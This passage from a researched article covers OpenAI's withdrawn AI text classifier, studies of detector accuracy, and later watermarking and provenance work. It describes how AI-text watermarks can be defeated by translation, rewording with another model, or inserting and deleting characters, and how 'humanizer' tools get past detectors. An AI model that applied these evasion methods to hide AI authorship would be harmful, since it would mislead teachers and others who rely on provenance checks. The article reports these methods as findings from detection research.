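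The classifier did little better on code. In *Is this Snippet Written by ChatGPT?*, Nguyen, Di Rocco and colleagues (2023) tested it on 100 Java programs of more than 1,000 characters each. Half were human solutions to textbook exercises and half were ChatGPT's. The classifier labelled 20 programs "likely", 42 "possibly", 35 "unclear" and 3 "unlikely". With "unclear" counted as human, it was right about 61 of the 100, while guessing would get about 50 right. The published counts do not quite add up, but they imply that the classifier flagged roughly half of the human programs. A detector that the same team trained on pairs of human and ChatGPT programs got 99 of the 100 right, so ChatGPT's code could be detected, at least when the test closely resembled the training data.

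In *Evaluating AIGC Detectors on Code Content*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) included both OpenAI tools in a much larger comparison of six detectors. They concluded that ChatGPT's code was even harder to detect than its prose.

In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024) tested whether people or software could spot AI-written answers to open-ended survey questions. Human judges got 76% right, but the researchers called automatic detection systems "currently completely unusable". OpenAI's classifier required at least 1,000 characters, so it would not have accepted an answer of two or three sentences.

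## The withdrawal and how people responded

OpenAI warned from the first day that the classifier would make mistakes. Jan Leike told O'Brien and Gecker that the method "is imperfect and it will be wrong sometimes". Lama Ahmad gave CNN a similar warning, saying that teachers "need to be really careful" about using its results in decisions on academic dishonesty (Kelly, *ChatGPT creator pulls AI detection tool due to ‘low rate of accuracy’*).

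Some school districts were already reconsidering their bans on ChatGPT. Seattle's public schools had blocked it on all school devices in December 2022, then reopened it to teachers who wanted to use it in lessons. "We can't afford to ignore it," a district spokesman told O'Brien and Gecker. Devin Page, the technology specialist in Maryland, said an initial panic about cheating had given way to a sense that "this is the future".

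### The note of 20 July 2023

In a short note at the top of the January launch post, OpenAI wrote that as of 20 July the classifier was "no longer available due to its low rate of accuracy". Futurism (2023) noticed that the link to the tool had disappeared from OpenAI's website, and Goodwin (2023), in *OpenAI’s AI Text Classifier no longer available*, reported that its old address showed a "Page Not Found" message. The news site Voicebot published *OpenAI Quietly Removes AI Writing Detector* on 24 July, and several other outlets covered the withdrawal on 26 July.

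The classifier's low accuracy was already public, since OpenAI had published the 26% and 9% figures at launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI discontinues its AI text detector due to lack of accuracy* said that its unreliability "was known all along". The withdrawal note gave no newer figures, so outsiders could not tell whether the classifier had got worse or OpenAI had become less willing to keep a weak tool online.

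OpenAI also promised less for text than for other media. It was "researching more effective provenance techniques" to establish where a text came from, but had "made a commitment to develop and deploy" such tools for audio and visual content. The Decoder thought the commitment was probably among those that AI companies had just voluntarily made to the White House. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI removes tool that could detect when a text is written by* (2023) listed Google, Meta and Microsoft among the other companies and watermarking among the measures.

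OpenAI did not explain why it withdrew the classifier in July, so any explanation of the timing is inference. The company had asked users whether an imperfect tool was useful, and its note said it was working to incorporate feedback, so the answers may have been discouraging. The school calendar may also have mattered because, as Kelly pointed out, teachers were preparing for their first full school year with ChatGPT, and a July withdrawal came before most of them could build the classifier into their routines.

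The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have deliberately released a weak detector to show that AI detectors in general don't work, a kind of "anti-marketing". But OpenAI chose a high threshold that kept false accusations down, which a company trying to discredit detectors would have had little reason to do.

### How people read the withdrawal

Many people took the failure as evidence against all AI detectors. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, argued on Twitter that OpenAI had inside information about its own chatbots. If it gave up, Walsh wrote, "there's probably no hope for outsiders like Turnitin", the plagiarism-checking company that had launched its own AI detector. Futurism wrote, "If they can't do it, nobody can." Goodwin, writing for search marketers, called the episode a reminder that similar tools often fail too.

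Del Castillo (2023), a librarian at Florida International University, posted the note on an American Library Association forum and asked colleagues whether reliable detection in coursework was possible or "a fruitless journey". Bret Kinsella, Voicebot's founder, praised OpenAI's honesty and thought people were too optimistic about what language models could do. Voicebot's article contrasted the withdrawal with competitors' claims. Turnitin advertised nearly 100% accuracy in detecting AI writing, while GPTZero claimed to identify 99% of human articles and 85% of AI ones.

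Universities had many other detection tools to rely on. According to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023), Turnitin said that 98% of its customers had adopted its detector and that it had checked 65 million essays in three months. Most universities had ignored academics' warnings that students would have few ways to defend themselves.

### What OpenAI has done since

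Around the start of the new school year, OpenAI went further than its July note. In advice published for teachers, it answered the question "Do AI detectors work?" with "In short, no." It added that none of the released tools, including its own, had proved reliable, as quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI admits that AI writing detectors don't work*. The magazine *American Libraries* reported the news to librarians.

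The 2026 version, OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, is more cautious about other companies' products. The answer is now "In short, not in our experience", and OpenAI declines to comment on how useful other developers' detectors are. But further down the same page, OpenAI still asserts that detectors cannot accurately identify AI-generated content.

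OpenAI also says on the page that when it tried to train a detector, the tool labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. It reports "indications" that the detector could disproportionately affect people who had learned English as a second language and students with a formulaic or concise style. OpenAI does not specify which of its detectors it means and gives no error rates.

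OpenAI advises teachers not to ask ChatGPT whether it wrote an essay, because its answers "have no basis in fact". It suggests asking students to share their ChatGPT conversations instead, so that the teacher can see how they used it.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had been working on watermarking, in which the model slightly favours certain words in a hidden pattern that software can later check for. The classifier relied instead on existing differences between human and AI writing. Willison (2024), commenting on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, wrote that OpenAI had had working watermark prototypes for a couple of years. In April 2023, while the classifier was online, OpenAI commissioned a survey in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one.

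In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI described the watermark as highly accurate and said it survived local changes such as paraphrasing. However, a user could defeat it by running the text through a translator, having another AI model reword it, or asking the original model to put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters.

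OpenAI was also concerned that a watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language, and that even a low false positive rate would produce many errors over a large volume of text. It was also studying metadata, a signed record of origin attached to the text, which it expected to produce no false positives. The record would presumably be lost if someone copied the words into a new document.

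OpenAI gave priority to images and sound, which it considered riskier than text. In May 2024 it offered researchers a detector for images from its own generator, DALL-E 3. In internal tests, the detector identified about 98% of those images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of non-AI images. It flagged only 5% to 10% of images from other AI models, so its task was much narrower than that of the text classifier, which had to recognise text from many companies' models.

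According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company added SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July. On 5 October 2026, it then announced that it was extending this work to text in the European Union "to comply with the EU AI Act". In June, the European Commission had published a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). By August, Google had built SynthID into its Gemini models and released a text version that other developers could use, according to InfoQ (2026).

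A watermark cannot fully replace a classifier, because it only identifies text from models that add one. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text. When OpenAI's public checking tool for images and audio finds no signal in an image, it likewise gives no firm conclusion about whether OpenAI's tools made the image.

### Whether other detectors can do better

OpenAI's inside knowledge probably did not give it the large advantage that Walsh's argument assumed. The classifier learned from finished texts, and other developers could collect similar examples by using the same chatbots. Control over the model matters a great deal for adding a watermark, but the classifier did not use one. In 2023, six of the 20 detectors that Pegoraro and colleagues tested caught more ChatGPT answers than OpenAI's did.

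More recent detectors have done far better on text that an AI wrote in full. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial products and an open-source RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2's output, like OpenAI's 2019 detector. They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020. Half were novel excerpts, and the rest were news articles, blogs, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. Four AI models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote passages matching each one in content and length. The table shows the error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with a range for the four models.

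| Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Open-source RoBERTa detector | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The open-source detector in the last row missed almost no AI texts because it labeled nearly everything AI-written, so one column is not enough to judge a detector.

These rates largely resolve the base-rate objection. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, GPTZero would catch at least 97 of them and wrongly flag about 6 human ones. Its precision would be about 94%, compared with 24% for OpenAI's classifier at its challenge-set rates.

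But those passages were not student essays, and they came from public datasets that the companies could have used to train their detectors. OpenAI's classifier had also appeared to perform very well on familiar text. Jabarian and Imas declared no conflicts of interest. Two University of Chicago programmes and Google's cloud research programme funded their work. Google makes one of the AI models they tested but none of the detectors.

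In a setting closer to the classroom, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Each applicant wrote at least five essays, mostly of 250 to 500 words. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so applicants in the 2020 to 2022 cycles almost certainly wrote their essays without it, and any flag marking those essays as AI-written was very probably false.

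GPTZero labeled at least one essay "AI written" with high confidence for 0.8% of these earlier applicants, and Pangram flagged at least one for 0.3%. Isley and colleagues found no sign that international applicants or people who had taken an English test got more false flags, unlike the TOEFL writers in Liang and colleagues' 2023 study. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its detector, but they also checked their main results with Pangram.

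The study could not measure how much AI writing the detectors missed, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI. In 2025, GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants and Pangram flagged 46%. Since there were so few false flags in the earlier years, a gap that large suggests that Pangram missed some AI essays or that the two products use different criteria to separate AI writing from mixed writing.

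Small error rates also add up when students hand in a lot of work. If a detector wrongly flags 0.2% of essays, a student who writes 40 honest essays over a degree has about an 8% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues note in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) that Turnitin reports a false positive rate below 1% for whole documents. If all 65 million essays Turnitin had checked by July 2023 were human-written, a 0.5% rate would have meant 325,000 false flags.

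### Newer models and edited text

Pudasaini and colleagues also show how a detector with good test results can fail on unfamiliar text. They built detectors that used measurable features such as sentence variety and number of paragraphs. One achieved an F1 score of 0.97 on the collection of essays, news and fiction it was trained on, but only 0.77 on a broader collection. It also missed 23% of texts from GPT-5.2, which came out after the training data was collected, but under 1% of those from Gemini 3 Pro. A detector trained on the broader collection missed 3% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18% of the Gemini 3 Pro texts.

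False positives were a bigger weakness. On 10,000 test texts from the broader collection, the second detector had an F1 score of about 0.8, yet it wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts, or 74%. It had learned to associate AI writing with few paragraphs, so its results depended partly on formatting. These were relatively simple research detectors, and their failures don't show that Pangram or GPTZero has the same fault. But because detectors can fail this way, a buyer needs results on unfamiliar writing and new models, with false positives reported separately.

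Jabarian and Imas also tested deliberate disguise by running their AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors. GPTZero missed around half or more of these passages in most categories. OriginalityAI missed about 5% of longer texts and up to 21% of shorter ones, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer texts. OpenAI was right that rewriting can defeat a detector, but in this test the effect depended heavily on which one was used.

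Text that a person and an AI wrote together is still hard to detect, even when nobody is trying to hide the AI use. When Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" labels as AI use, Pangram flagged between 6% and 12% of applicants in the years before ChatGPT was available. A school that used this label to catch partial AI use would have to accept many more false accusations.

*Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on mixed writing. ChatGPT edited or rewrote the introductions of 30 articles from healthcare simulation journals to different degrees. Three free detectors then estimated what percentage of each text was AI-generated. The table gives their average estimates.

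| Version of the introduction | ZeroGPT | Phrasly | Grammarly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | 6.5% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| ChatGPT checked spelling and punctuation | 20.2% | 24.8% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT also edited grammar, structure and readability | 43.1% | 45.1% | 11.5% |
| ChatGPT wrote it from the original's main points | 89.9% | 85.6% | 62.5% |
| ChatGPT wrote it from the title alone | 92.5% | 92.4% | 50.0% |

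ZeroGPT and Phrasly gave higher scores as ChatGPT did more of the work. But they gave nearly the same scores to a text based on the authors' own ideas and one that ChatGPT had made up from a title, and Grammarly rated the made-up text as less AI-generated than the other.

Cheng and colleagues also planned to include GPTZero, but dropped it because it often labelled human writing as mostly AI-written in a pilot with introductions from five articles. That sample is far too small to outweigh the two larger studies, but the result is a reason to test a detector on the kind of writing it will be used on.
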